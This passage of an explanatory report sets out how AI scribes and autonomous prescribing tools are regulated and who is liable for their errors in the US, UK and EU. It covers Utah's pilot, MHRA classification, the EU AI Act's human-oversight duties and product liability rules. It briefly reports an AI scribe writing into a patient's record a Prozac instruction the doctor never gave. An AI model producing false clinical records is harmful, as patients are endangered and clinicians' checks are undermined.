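AI scribes face hardly any federal checks. Digital Trends reports that US regulators do not classify them as medical devices, and Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay that no federal safeguard existed to vet them. Hospitals generally require the clinician to sign the note, and a clinician who signs a false one is an obvious defendant in a malpractice claim. Whether the vendor shares the cost depends largely on its contract with the hospital.

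For autonomous tools, there may be no such clinician. The maker of IDx-DR says it accepts liability for the tool's performance and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, and its agreement with Utah leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy against the company. But Nonalgorithmic reports that under the company's terms of service, no physician–patient relationship exists, damages are capped and disputes go to individual arbitration. Patients may therefore have a right to compensation but find it hard to use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor whose commentary TechTarget describes, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. Utah has since listed changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements and promised clearer liability provisions for August AI. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name although no clinician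 writes it, so it is unclear what that person would be accountable for.

Utah could waive only its own laws for the pilot. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The exemption for software that advises professionals doesn't cover software that deals directly with patients, so the pilot depends on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which a later administration could reverse.

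### United Kingdom

Under NHS England's guidance, users must check and approve every scribe output and are accountable for what enters the record. A patient harmed by a wrong note would normally claim against the hospital or practice, and state-backed schemes pay most such claims in England. The organisation might then try to recover money from the supplier.

It is less clear whether the scribes themselves are medical devices. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had not classified AI scribes as medical devices. They therefore don't have to pass the MHRA's tests of safety and effectiveness before use. NHS England was stricter when it first issued its guidance in April 2025. It considered scribes that summarise with generative AI likely to be medical devices and expected suppliers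 to register them in at least class I, the lowest-risk class.

The difference may be small in practice, because most manufacturers of class I devices declare their own compliance with the requirements. In either case, no outside body would have to count the errors in a scribe's notes, so patients in England depend mostly on the clinician's check. The Next Web describes an error that this check missed, in which a note recorded an instruction to continue Prozac that the doctor had never given.

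### European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

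Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to review every output. It requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, and requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of biometric identification. A hospital could therefore let software clear normal chest X-rays and still comply, as long as qualified staff monitor it and can intervene. Making staff aware of automation bias may not help much, since planted errors lowered physicians' scores in Qazi's first trial despite their training.

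Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers most diagnostic software. A scribe that only writes up a conversation may not be a device, in which case the high-risk duties would not apply. Those duties are not yet in force, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk AI.

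Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. If such a decision uses health data, it usually requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A screening programme that let software clear mammograms would need one or the other if a clear result counts as such a decision.

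National law determines when a clinician or hospital has to pay for an error. The revised Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts may presume a defect if one is likely and the technical evidence is too complex for the patient to prove it. A wrong output alone may not prove a defect, since even a good tool misses some cases, so the manufacturer's claimed error rate and the tests behind it could become important evidence.
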